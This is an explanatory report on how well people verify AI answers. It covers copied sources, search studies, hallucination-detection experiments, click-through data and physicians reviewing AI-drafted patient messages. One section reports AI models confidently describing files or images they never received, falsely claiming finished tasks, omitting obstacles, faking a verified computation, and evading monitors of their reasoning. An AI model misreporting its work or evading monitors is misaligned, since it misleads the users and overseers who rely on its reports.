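A checker who doubts one page will usually look for others. Whether their agreement is evidence for the claim depends on how each page came to contain it. Suppose the checker starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the claim is true, and a website would publish it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Finding the claim there multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which makes the claim 80% likely to be true. If three such sites investigated independently and all published the claim, the odds rise to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98%.

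Now suppose the second and third sites copied the first. They would have published the claim whether or not it was true, so each multiplies the odds by 1/1 = 1. The checker should still be only 80% confident after finding all three pages.

If an assistant took its answer from the page it cites, their agreement adds no evidence that the claim is true. Asking a second assistant adds little if it retrieves the same pages or learned from similar training data. To get independent confirmation, the checker has to trace the claim back to people who had their own access to the facts. Identical wording or a shared mistake suggests that pages have a common origin.

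### When searching raises belief in false news

Copied stories may help explain why searching online to evaluate misinformation can make it seem more believable. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023), a paper in *Nature*, reports five experiments in which people in the United States judged whether popular recent news articles were true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. The researchers used the most common verdict from six professional fact-checkers as the correct answer.

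In the first and fifth experiments, one group was instructed to search online before judging an article and another was not. In the other three, each participant judged an article, searched online, and judged it again. The table shows, in percentage points, how searching changed the share of articles that participants rated as true.

| Experiment | Articles judged | Change for false articles | Change for true articles |
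|---|---|---|---|
| 1, separate groups | Within 48 hours of publication | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2, same people twice | Within 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| 3, same people twice | 3 to 6 months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4, same people twice | COVID-19 articles, within 72 hours | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| 5, separate groups | Within 72 hours | +10.7 | +15.0 |

Searching raised belief in false articles in every experiment. In the second experiment, 17.6% of participants who had correctly rated an article as false or misleading changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed to false. The third experiment used the same articles months later, after fact-checkers had time to respond, and the effect was almost as large.

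Searching also raised belief in true articles, although the changes in the second and fourth experiments were too small to distinguish from chance. It seems to have made people more likely to believe what they read, whether it was true or false. That may be acceptable for someone who reads mostly true news, but it is bad for a reviewer whose job is to catch false items.

In the fifth experiment, participants in the search group installed a browser extension that saved their Google results, and the researchers rated the sites with scores from NewsGuard, a service that grades news outlets for reliability. Belief in false articles rose among people for whom at least 10% of the results came from unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. This comparison can't prove that unreliable results caused the false belief, because the researchers did not assign results at random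 and the people who got them may have differed in other ways.

The wording of a search strongly affected its results. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of this gap came from searches that found the original article, but the figures were still 57% and 18% when it was excluded. One false article claimed that the US faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that used the full phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Aslett and colleagues explain that unreliable publishers reuse one another's stories and distinctive phrases, so searching for such a phrase can return a page of results that all repeat the same claim.

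Searching online sometimes makes people more skeptical of false claims. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 participants rated the credibility of misleading videos' content at 2.2 after watching them and 1.9 after searching online. They already found the videos fairly unconvincing before searching, which may have led them to look for rebuttals.

None of these participants was checking an AI answer. Aslett and colleagues ran their experiments before ChatGPT was released, when the web had much less AI-written text. Still, a user who pastes an assistant's sentence into a search engine is doing much the same thing as the participants who pasted in headlines, and is likely to find pages that share the sentence's wording, including any the assistant drew on. A neutral search for the topic is more likely to find other accounts.

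### Claims about the assistant's own work

Some claims have no outside source. If an assistant writes that it has read a contract, no website can confirm that claim. The upload may have failed, the file may have been a scan without readable text, or the system may have cut the text off at a length limit. The assistant can still write a plausible summary from the file name and its general knowledge of contracts.

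OpenAI measured this behaviour in the deception tests it introduced with the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It deleted images from prompts, then asked models about them. Its earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, October 2026), an essay that credits Claude as its author, repeats OpenAI's figures and is not a second measurement.

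Both models are now old, but the problem persists. The essay reports that in one external test, the later GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include tests called "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool".

Even an accurate report can omit the most important thing. An agent might accurately describe the three analyses it completed without mentioning that the file for a fourth was missing. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026, it disclosed that the models had failed to mention obstacles. It added that new instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, but a user who receives only the final report cannot tell whether the instructions worked in a given case.

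The evidence that can settle such a claim is a record of the work or the work itself.

| Claim | Evidence to look for | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "I read the file" | A system log of the text the model received | The model may have ignored or misread parts of it |
| "All the tests pass" | The test output, or a fresh run on the delivered code | The tests may not cover the fault |
| "I calculated this value" | The code and its input data | The method may be unsuitable |
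| "I searched and found nothing" | The list of searches and results | Better search terms might have found something |

The record should come from the software that ran the tools, because a log the model wrote is another claim that needs checking. The model's written reasoning is also doubtful evidence. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitors of that reasoning better than its predecessor did.

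Rasheed and colleagues point out that logs typically record an agent's searches, the papers it retrieved and the code it ran, but not how this evidence led to the conclusions. Rerunning the whole agent may not help, because it may make different choices the second time. Rerunning the saved code is more informative. In one of The AI Scientist's projects, the plan was to compare several settings, but after later revisions the code effectively tested only one. The paper still described the full comparison. A checker could have seen the difference by reading or rerunning the code.

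Sometimes even rerunning the code is not enough. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI introduced as its flagship model in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), edited an internal research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation, although it had not. When a user challenged it, the model found that the script assigned the known target value instead of computing it from the integral. Rerunning the script would have produced the "correct" number again, so only someone who read the code would have caught the error.

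Users of ordinary chat products often can't see logs or code. To check whether an assistant received a whole document, they can ask it to quote a sentence from the last page and then look for that sentence in the file.

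## How well do people spot hallucinations when asked to look?

Most of these checks take effort, so readers tend to make them only when something in an answer looks doubtful. Several experiments have tested how well lay people's doubts match actual errors by asking participants to rate the accuracy of true and false AI answers. On average, participants rated false answers lower than true ones, but they missed many individual errors, especially small ones.

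### Small errors, large errors and a warning

For *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar, Seo and colleagues recruited 419 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read 18 general-knowledge questions with answers from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023. The researchers had prompted the model to write three versions of every answer: one true, one with a minor hallucination and one with a major hallucination. For a question about the colour of the sun seen from space, the true answer was white, the minor hallucination was "pale violet hue", and the major one was neon green, supposedly kept secret by the world's space agencies.

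Participants saw six answers of each kind and rated their accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), with 3 meaning unsure. About half of the participants saw a warning with every answer, modelled on ChatGPT's own: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The researchers counted a hallucination as caught if the participant rated it 1 or 2.

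| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, true answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Average rating, minor hallucinations | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Average rating, major hallucinations | 2.56 | 2.30 |
| Hit rate, minor hallucinations | 25% | 32% |
| Hit rate, major hallucinations | 48% | 57% |

Someone clicking at random would choose 1 or 2 for 40% of answers, so participants caught minor hallucinations less often than chance. They could still somewhat distinguish minor hallucinations from true answers, since they rated the hallucinations lower. But they tended to believe what they read, and an "unsure" rating counted as a miss. They rated 72% of true answers 4 or 5, so their false alarm rate was at most 28%.

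The warning lowered the ratings of false answers and left those of true answers almost unchanged, so it did not make people distrust everything, as a general warning could. The gain was modest, though. Even with the warning beside every answer, participants missed about two-thirds of the minor hallucinations and were no less willing to "like" or "share" false answers. The typical session lasted about 16 minutes, and the warning would probably have less effect on someone who had seen it every day for a year.

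### With the right answer on the screen

Participants in that experiment had only their own knowledge to rely on. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether search results help. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote the answers, and 560 US adults each rated nine of them, three of each kind. One group saw only the questions and answers. Another also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for each question. The third had to run a search, using either a pre-filled query or their own wording, and upload a screenshot of the results. The table gives average accuracy ratings.

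| Group | True answers | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results (191 people) | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Supplied results (192 people) | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search (177 people) | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results lowered people's ratings of false answers by between 0.24 and 0.38 points, whether they ran the search themselves or were given the results. People who ran the search themselves also rated true answers higher, but those who were given results did not. Every group still rated answers with minor hallucinations above the midpoint of 3, although about 91% of the search results contained a correct answer.

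One likely reason is that most of a slightly wrong answer agrees with the search results. A reader who skims them for confirmation will find some, and has to compare details to notice the error. The rating scale may also be partly responsible, because a participant who spots one false detail in an otherwise sound answer can reasonably call it "somewhat accurate" and give it a 4. We therefore can't tell from the 3.4 average how many people noticed the error. The hit rates from the 2024 experiment are a better measure of that.

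Participants who ran their own searches were also more confident in their judgments. Their average confidence in rating true answers was 4.32 out of 5, compared with 3.91 in the group without search results. For minor hallucinations, which people found hardest to judge, the averages were 3.73 and 3.53, a difference that could be chance. There was no sign that searching made people more cautious about these answers.

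These results seem to conflict with those of Aslett and colleagues, who found that searching made people more likely to believe false news. The difference is probably due to what the searches returned. To get the supplied results, the researchers searched for the question, not the false answer, and the questions had well-documented answers. Few websites are likely to have repeated a falsehood that a model had just made up for an experiment, whereas copies of the false news stories were already online.

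### When an AI explains its verdict

A user who doubts a claim can also ask an AI model whether it is true. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared this with reading sources. Eighty crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims, half of them false. Other crowdworkers had used Wikipedia to write the claims, aiming to fool people, and checking each one took at least two separate sentences from the encyclopedia.

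People with no help judged 59% of the claims correctly. A group that read ten relevant Wikipedia passages reached 73% and took about 2.5 minutes per claim. Another group read a short explanation in which GPT-3.5 gave its verdict based on the same passages, and reached 74% in about one minute per claim.

The explanations seem less helpful once the good ones are separated from the bad. GPT-3.5's verdict was right for 78% of the claims, so a participant who accepted every verdict would have scored about 78%, better than the group did, without catching any of its errors. The next table divides the claims by whether GPT-3.5's verdict was right and shows how often each group judged them correctly.

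| What participants saw | GPT-3.5's verdict right | GPT-3.5's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

If we treat the AI's verdict as the claim under review, the explanation group had a hit rate of 35% and a false alarm rate of 13%. On the claims GPT-3.5 got wrong, these participants did worse than unaided people, who had to guess and were right about half the time. The wrong explanations gave participants a reason to choose the wrong side.

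Participants' comments help explain why they accepted ChatGPT's wrong explanations. Many found the explanations convincing, especially those that quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT. Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they do not seem to have hesitated over the wrong ones.

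When participants rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself (41% of cases). In one explanation, the model rejected the claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York, then wrote that he had died in Massachusetts and been buried in the Bronx, which is in New York. Current models probably contradict themselves less often, so readers probably have this clue less often.

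Showing people arguments for both sides removed much of the harm but also much of the benefit, because GPT-3.5 could write a convincing argument for a false claim. For example, it supported the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins by making up that ranking, although he was fifth. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw the passages along with the explanation were right 43% of the time, compared with 35% for those who saw only the explanation, but with only 16 people per group this difference could be chance.

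A larger experiment had similar results. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 US adults 15 statements that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the statements were wrong. Participants could consult the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or an explanation by GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. Their overall accuracy was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation, differences small enough to be chance. But they accepted 86.5% of the statements with the explanation, compared with 71.5% with the article and 64.7% with the paragraphs.

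These figures are enough to estimate how many errors each group caught. With hit rate h, false alarm rate f and a base rate of 30%,

accuracy = 0.3h + 0.7(1 − f)

acceptance = 0.3(1 − h) + 0.7(1 − f).

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 0.6h − 0.3, which gives h, and then either line gives f.

| What participants consulted | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Seconds per correct judgment |
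|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 33 |
| AI explanation | 41% | 2% | 25 |

The groups with similar accuracy judged the statements very differently. Participants who read the AI's explanations accepted nearly every statement, which helped their accuracy because 70% of the statements were true, but they missed more than half of the errors. Accuracy counts true statements accepted as well as errors caught, so the 84% average in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), a brain-imaging study of 27 people, cannot be compared directly with the hit rates here.

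The design put the AI explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they instructed that AI to justify the answer whether it was right or wrong. Despite this instruction, it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong. A model asked whether an answer is right should do better, but a user who asks a chatbot "why is this right?" makes much the same request as the researchers did.

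Hit rates were much higher with the full article and the paragraphs than in any part of the 2024 experiment. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but it helps to have a short, reliable text that contains the answer. Lists and summaries were still harder to judge than simple facts such as a study's location.

### Do newer models change the picture?

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) later repeated the basic comparison with newer models in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. In October 2025, they had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write true and false answers to general questions. Of the 599 participants, 121 had an assistant that never refused to answer. These participants rated true answers 3.98 on average and hallucinations 3.06.

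The figure for true answers is the same as in the unaided groups of 2024 and 2025. The figure for hallucinations is close to the 3.01 for major hallucinations in 2025. However, the 2026 study did not separate minor from major hallucinations, so it cannot show whether newer models' falsehoods are more convincing. It gives no sign that people have become much better at spotting them.

The other participants saw two or four refusals among their 18 answers. This did not change how accurate they thought the remaining answers were, so they did not take refusals as a sign that the assistant answered only when it was sure. People who strongly disliked uncertainty were somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points higher than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for people who minded uncertainty least.

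All of these researchers deliberately wrote false answers or used claims designed to fool people. Natural errors are harder to collect, partly because models keep improving. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) planned to use questions that earlier AI models had answered badly, but found that current models answered most of them correctly. They kept one question and wrote five more, then sampled GPT-4.1, with web search on, until it produced both a right and a wrong answer to each. The 199 participants saw three right and three wrong answers and could look up anything. Some still accepted wrong answers without question, while others distrusted right ones.

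### How the designs affect the results

In most of the experiments, the task itself implied that some answers were wrong. Nahar's participants rated accuracy after every answer, and Irons and colleagues' participants had to click a tick or a cross. People using an assistant for everyday tasks get no such reminder, so they probably spot fewer hallucinations than the hit rates above suggest. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), up to 51.3% of participants accepted a false answer without checking it against the video, and average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5.

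Errors were also unusually frequent. Two-thirds of the answers were false in the 2024 and 2025 experiments, and half were false in the 2026 group without refusals, compared with about 14% in the October 2026 test on voting logistics. People who see many errors grow wary. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI tool for a diagram-making task. The tool made mistakes in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases, and people who saw more mistakes used it less. The same wariness in a fact-checking experiment would probably raise both the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

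The effect of using deliberate errors is less clear. Some major hallucinations, like the secret green sun, were more outlandish than most natural ones, and so easier to catch. Nahar's team also left out obscure topics, where models tend to err more and readers know less, so its results probably overstate how well people catch hallucinations. Irons and colleagues, however, edited their false answers to match the true ones in format and detail. Natural errors may not match as closely, which could make them easier to catch.

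Other features of the experiments may make people seem worse at spotting hallucinations than they are. The unaided groups had no sources to consult. None of the experiments selected people for expertise, so a physician judging medical answers might catch more. Most participants had little to lose from a wrong judgment.

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested what happens when mistakes cost money. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always answer "I don't know", and some could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got these details wrong almost every time. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got them right, but all three failed on the hardest question.

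Participants in the first experiment declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. In a later experiment that also measured confidence, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9. It is reasonable to trust an assistant that is usually right, and participants had little reason to expect one that was nearly always wrong. But many participants without AI declined to answer because they didn't know the details, and this rarely stopped those who had it.

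In the same experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They asked the AI for advice slightly less often, and their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17%. Real stakes may therefore make people somewhat more careful than Nahar's participants were. But the participants with money at stake still answered "I don't know", which cost nothing, to only about 2% of the questions, so they lost more than 6 cents per question on average.

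## How often do users check sources unprompted?

Outside such experiments, people decide for themselves whether to check an AI answer. In surveys, most say they check or click through at least sometimes, but browsing records suggest they rarely open the sources that come with an AI answer.

### What users say

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports some of the highest rates of checking. In the winter of 2024–25, the researchers surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about using ChatGPT and similar tools. Of the 187 who used them, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% selectively, and 11% never.

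These participants probably check more than most people. The researchers recruited them through a university's channels, LinkedIn and email, and 82% already knew about hallucinations. Some also said they always verified outputs but admitted that they accepted AI summaries uncritically. Ryser and colleagues cite two larger surveys that found less checking. In a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. In one by the consultancy EY, fewer than a third of users regularly verified it.

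The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025, and 54% had seen an AI-generated search answer in the previous week. Of those who had, 33% said they always or often clicked the links in such answers, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never.

*Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports on a UK Ipsos study that asked people whether they would click a link to a media site. Among ChatGPT users, 26% said they would click at least one, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview (the summary at the top of the results page) and 37% for Google's chat-style AI Mode. The AOP, a trade body for online publishers, commissioned the study, and its members lose traffic when readers do not click. The question also left out other sources that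 a careful user might prefer, such as government websites.

A much lower figure, 4%, comes from the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). It is the share of all respondents in 27 countries and territories who always or often click through from a chatbot to a news source, and only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news. Among those users, the share was 42%, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The 4% is therefore easy to misread under a heading like "Almost nobody clicks through to original sources", which The Decoder uses in *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*.

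### What users do

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses browsing records rather than self-reports. In March 2025, 900 US adults let software track the pages they visited. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. People clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to results pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary, and ended their browsing session on 26%, compared with 16%.

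The Reuters Institute's 2025 survey is hard to reconcile with Pew's analysis, although the institute cites that analysis and calls its own results "broadly in line with web-tracking data." If a third of the people who see AI answers clicked a link even half the time, the overall click rate would be about 17%, far higher than Pew found. The size of the gap suggests that many people overstate how often they click, though Pew's data cover only the United States and survey respondents may think mainly of searches that mattered to them.

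AI summaries appear more often for long searches and questions, which could partly explain why people click less when they see one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the Pew data, adjusting for the type of search and each person's habits, and found that people still clicked less when they saw a summary. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) gives stronger evidence from a randomised experiment, which recruited 1,065 US Chrome users in January 2026 and used a browser extension to hide the summaries from some of them.

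One experiment hid Google's AI summaries from some users. On searches that would normally have shown a summary, people made an average of 0.61 clicks on ordinary results when it was hidden and 0.38 when it was visible, so the summaries cut these clicks by about 38%. Users without summaries were no less satisfied with their searches. Summaries appeared for about 42% of searches in the experiment, so Google now seems to show them much more often than before.

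### Why a click is an imperfect measure

Pew's 1% probably understates how often people check. The researchers recorded at most three links per summary, although many summaries cite more. They also looked only at the next page a person visited, so they missed anyone who opened a source later. On a phone, the sources may stay hidden until the user taps "Show more". The researchers collected the summaries in April by rerunning the March searches, and some links may have changed by then.

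People can also check an answer without clicking a cited link, by opening an ordinary search result, searching again in other words, or comparing the answer with what they already know. Some of the clicks on ordinary results in Pew's data were probably checks, but the records don't show how many.

Many people click on sources for reasons other than checking them. When the Reuters Institute asked chatbot users in 2026 why they clicked through to news sources, 51% said they wanted more detail. According to The Decoder, 44% wanted to verify the news and 43% wanted to learn about the source. In the 2025 survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. If people clicked mainly to check the answers, those who distrusted them should click more. The Reuters Institute also suggests that clicking may create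 trust, because readers see that the source matches the answer.

### Sources one click away

The best evidence on how sources affect users comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly.

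With each question, participants saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system whose responses the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Participants did not know that Theta was wrong half the time. Some of its answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the sources, but the researchers told them not to search the web themselves. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

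| What came with Theta's answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave no explanation, adding sources cut participants' agreement with its wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised their agreement with its right answers by 6. Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. When Theta gave both an explanation and sources, participants accepted wrong answers almost as often as when it gave neither.

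Each of the 308 participants had four questions with sources. Most (189) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one on all four questions. Overall, participants opened a source on 25.8% of the questions that had any. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people used ChatGPT on a video call while explaining their thinking aloud, and the rate was 63.8%. Having a researcher present may have encouraged them to check.

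When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked on sources gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. Those who clicked also spent about twice as long on the question. But participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful or may have already doubted the answer, so Kim and colleagues cannot say how much of the difference came from reading the sources.

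Even those who clicked accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the sources were all real and relevant and tended to be accurate. A reader still has to find and compare two population figures to settle the question about Brazil. Users of real assistants also encounter dead links and pages that do not support the claim, so clicking may help them less.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026) also found low click rates in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*. They asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI assistants, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but students hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked about 12%. Most satisfaction scores were above 4 out of 5, even for some assistants with poor references. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, and hovering is a rough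 measure of attention.

### Trusting citations without reading them

Citations can reassure people who never read them. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built a website where 303 people could ask GPT-4 ten questions of their own. Participants saw answers with no citations, one citation or five, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some of those who saw citations got links from a Google search for pages relevant to the answer, while others got links taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

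People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones. Even the relevant pages were not used to produce the answers, because the website searched for them only after GPT-4 had replied.

Participants checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, and 83 of the 197 people who saw citations checked at least once. "Checking" meant only moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, so the share who read a source was probably lower.

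Trust was lower for answers that people checked. Ding and colleagues link this to the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means monitoring them less. On that view, people who already doubted an answer were more likely to check it. But checking may also have caused doubt, especially when a random citation pointed to an unrelated site. Irrelevant citations seem to make an answer more credible only until someone checks them. People who checked random citations gave the answers an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference small enough to be chance.

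### When it makes sense not to check

Not checking is often reasonable. Suppose that an answer has a probability p of being wrong, and that acting on the error would cost the user L. A check that catches the error with probability d then saves p × d × L on average. If the check costs c in time and effort, it pays when

p × d × L > c.

With p = 1%, d = 95% and c = $3 (about six minutes of someone's time at $30 an hour), a check is worth making if an error would cost more than $3/(0.01 × 0.95), or about $316. The check saves $47.50 on average if the error would cost $5,000, but only $0.19 if the error would cost $20.

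The right value of p depends on which errors the user is worried about. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that 1–2% of assistants' citations were hallucinated, so 1% is reasonable for someone worried only about invented links. But about 14% of the chatbot answers on voting logistics in October 2026 were wrong or outdated. At that rate, a $3 check is worth making if an error would lead to a loss of more than about $23.

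The value of d depends on the check, and it is close to zero if the user opens only the cited page and that page is wrong. The rule also leaves out false alarms, where a user rejects a true answer. A full calculation would subtract any loss this causes from the benefit of checking.

Users can catch some errors without checking sources, before the errors do much harm. A programmer about to run a short piece of code on test data will often find out whether it works, so looking up each command first would add little. Someone who asks for birthday party ideas has almost nothing to verify. Pew's 1% figure therefore doesn't prove that people are careless, because the records don't show how much was at stake in each search.

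A quarter of the participants in Ryser and colleagues' survey said they decided whether to verify an answer by considering the consequences of an error. One participant was more likely to check when a mistake would matter more, when they knew less about the subject, and when the answer seemed illogical.

### Misjudging the chance of an error

Checking selectively works only if users can estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong and how much harm an error would cause. They often misjudge the likelihood because they go by how the answer looks. One of Ryser's participants checked answers only if they "seem wrong or unclear to me", and another followed a "gut instinct". Users who decide this way will skip the check when a false answer is fluent and plausible.

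Experience is also a poor guide to how often an AI makes errors, because users learn only about the errors they notice. In the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people who had no warning caught about a quarter of minor hallucinations. If a user who catches errors at that rate has noticed one minor error in the last hundred answers, those answers probably contained about four.

Some users also misunderstand how the models work. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) surveyed 63 computer engineering students. Some thought that a model looks up answers in an internal database, which would make an invented answer seem less likely than it is. Others took a lack of sources as a sign of hallucination. That can be a useful warning, but false answers can come with sources too. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised participants'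 average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although it made them less likely to agree with Theta.

Users can also overestimate d. In the student survey, 30% of the comments about verification described going back to the same model, for example by repeating the question or asking how confident it was. Repeating a question can expose a guess that changes each time, like DeepSeek's guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday, but not a mistake the model makes every time.

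In the Ipsos study, almost 40% of people who used Google's AI Mode daily finished their search there without going to another site, compared with about a quarter of those who used it once a month. Reeves concludes that familiarity makes people complacent, but the comparison can't show that regular use is the cause, because people who are satisfied with AI answers may use AI Mode more often.

### Misjudging the stakes

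The loss L can be hard to see when the question seems ordinary. One of Ryser's participants said they would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions in areas they knew nothing about, but relied heavily on its accuracy for "everyday questions or purchasing decisions". Relying on it may be fine for choosing a kettle, but a wrong answer about a used car could cost thousands of dollars.

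Users sometimes cannot estimate the loss because they don't know the fact that the answer left out. For example, a patient on warfarin who asks about ibuprofen may think the worst outcome is that the pill doesn't work.

Stakes can also rise after the user has read the answer. A student may look up a statistic out of curiosity and reasonably accept it without checking, then use it in an essay a month later without remembering where it came from. The loss may fall on someone other than the user. An employee who pastes an unchecked figure into a report saves a few minutes, while a client who relies on it may lose money. If the employee considers only their own likely embarrassment, they will check too little.

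These mistakes multiply. In the $5,000 example, suppose the user thinks the chance of an error is 0.2% instead of 1%, and that the loss would be $1,000. The check then seems to save only $1.90 on average, less than its $3 cost, so the user skips it, although it would really save $47.50.

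## Do trained professionals catch more errors?

Lay users often miss errors because they do not know the subject, so an obvious remedy is to have experts check instead. Medicine offers the best tests, because researchers can plant a known error in an AI's advice and see how a clinician responds. Expertise helps in many of these experiments, but doctors also let through errors that they almost certainly know enough to catch.

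### Four bad drafts in eighteen

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to draft doctors' replies to patients' online messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. For a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 such drafts in a simulation. Four drafts contained planted errors: a misspelt drug name, outdated COVID-19 vaccine guidance, a failure to recognise signs of a blood clot, and generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the last error, although ketoacidosis can kill without prompt treatment.

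PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that physicians missed two-thirds of the errors on average, and only one physician addressed all four. Each error was missed by 13 to 15 physicians. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without edits. At least four physicians per error must therefore have edited the draft but left the error in, so an edited draft is weak evidence that anyone checked it. Afterwards, 75% of the participants said the drafts were safe to use.

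Some of the physicians may not have known that the vaccine guidance had changed. Ignorance is a much less likely reason for missing the error in the ketoacidosis draft, since primary care physicians learn to recognise the condition in training. Opening the sources would not have helped them catch it, because accurate advice about stomach viruses can still be wrong for this child.

Fourteen of the drafts were sound, and Biro and colleagues suspect that this made the physicians less vigilant. If so, more accurate models may make the remaining errors harder to catch. The study had no group that wrote replies from scratch, so it cannot show how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft. Physicians may also treat drafts differently in real inboxes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few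 of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they sent.

### Twenty hours of AI training

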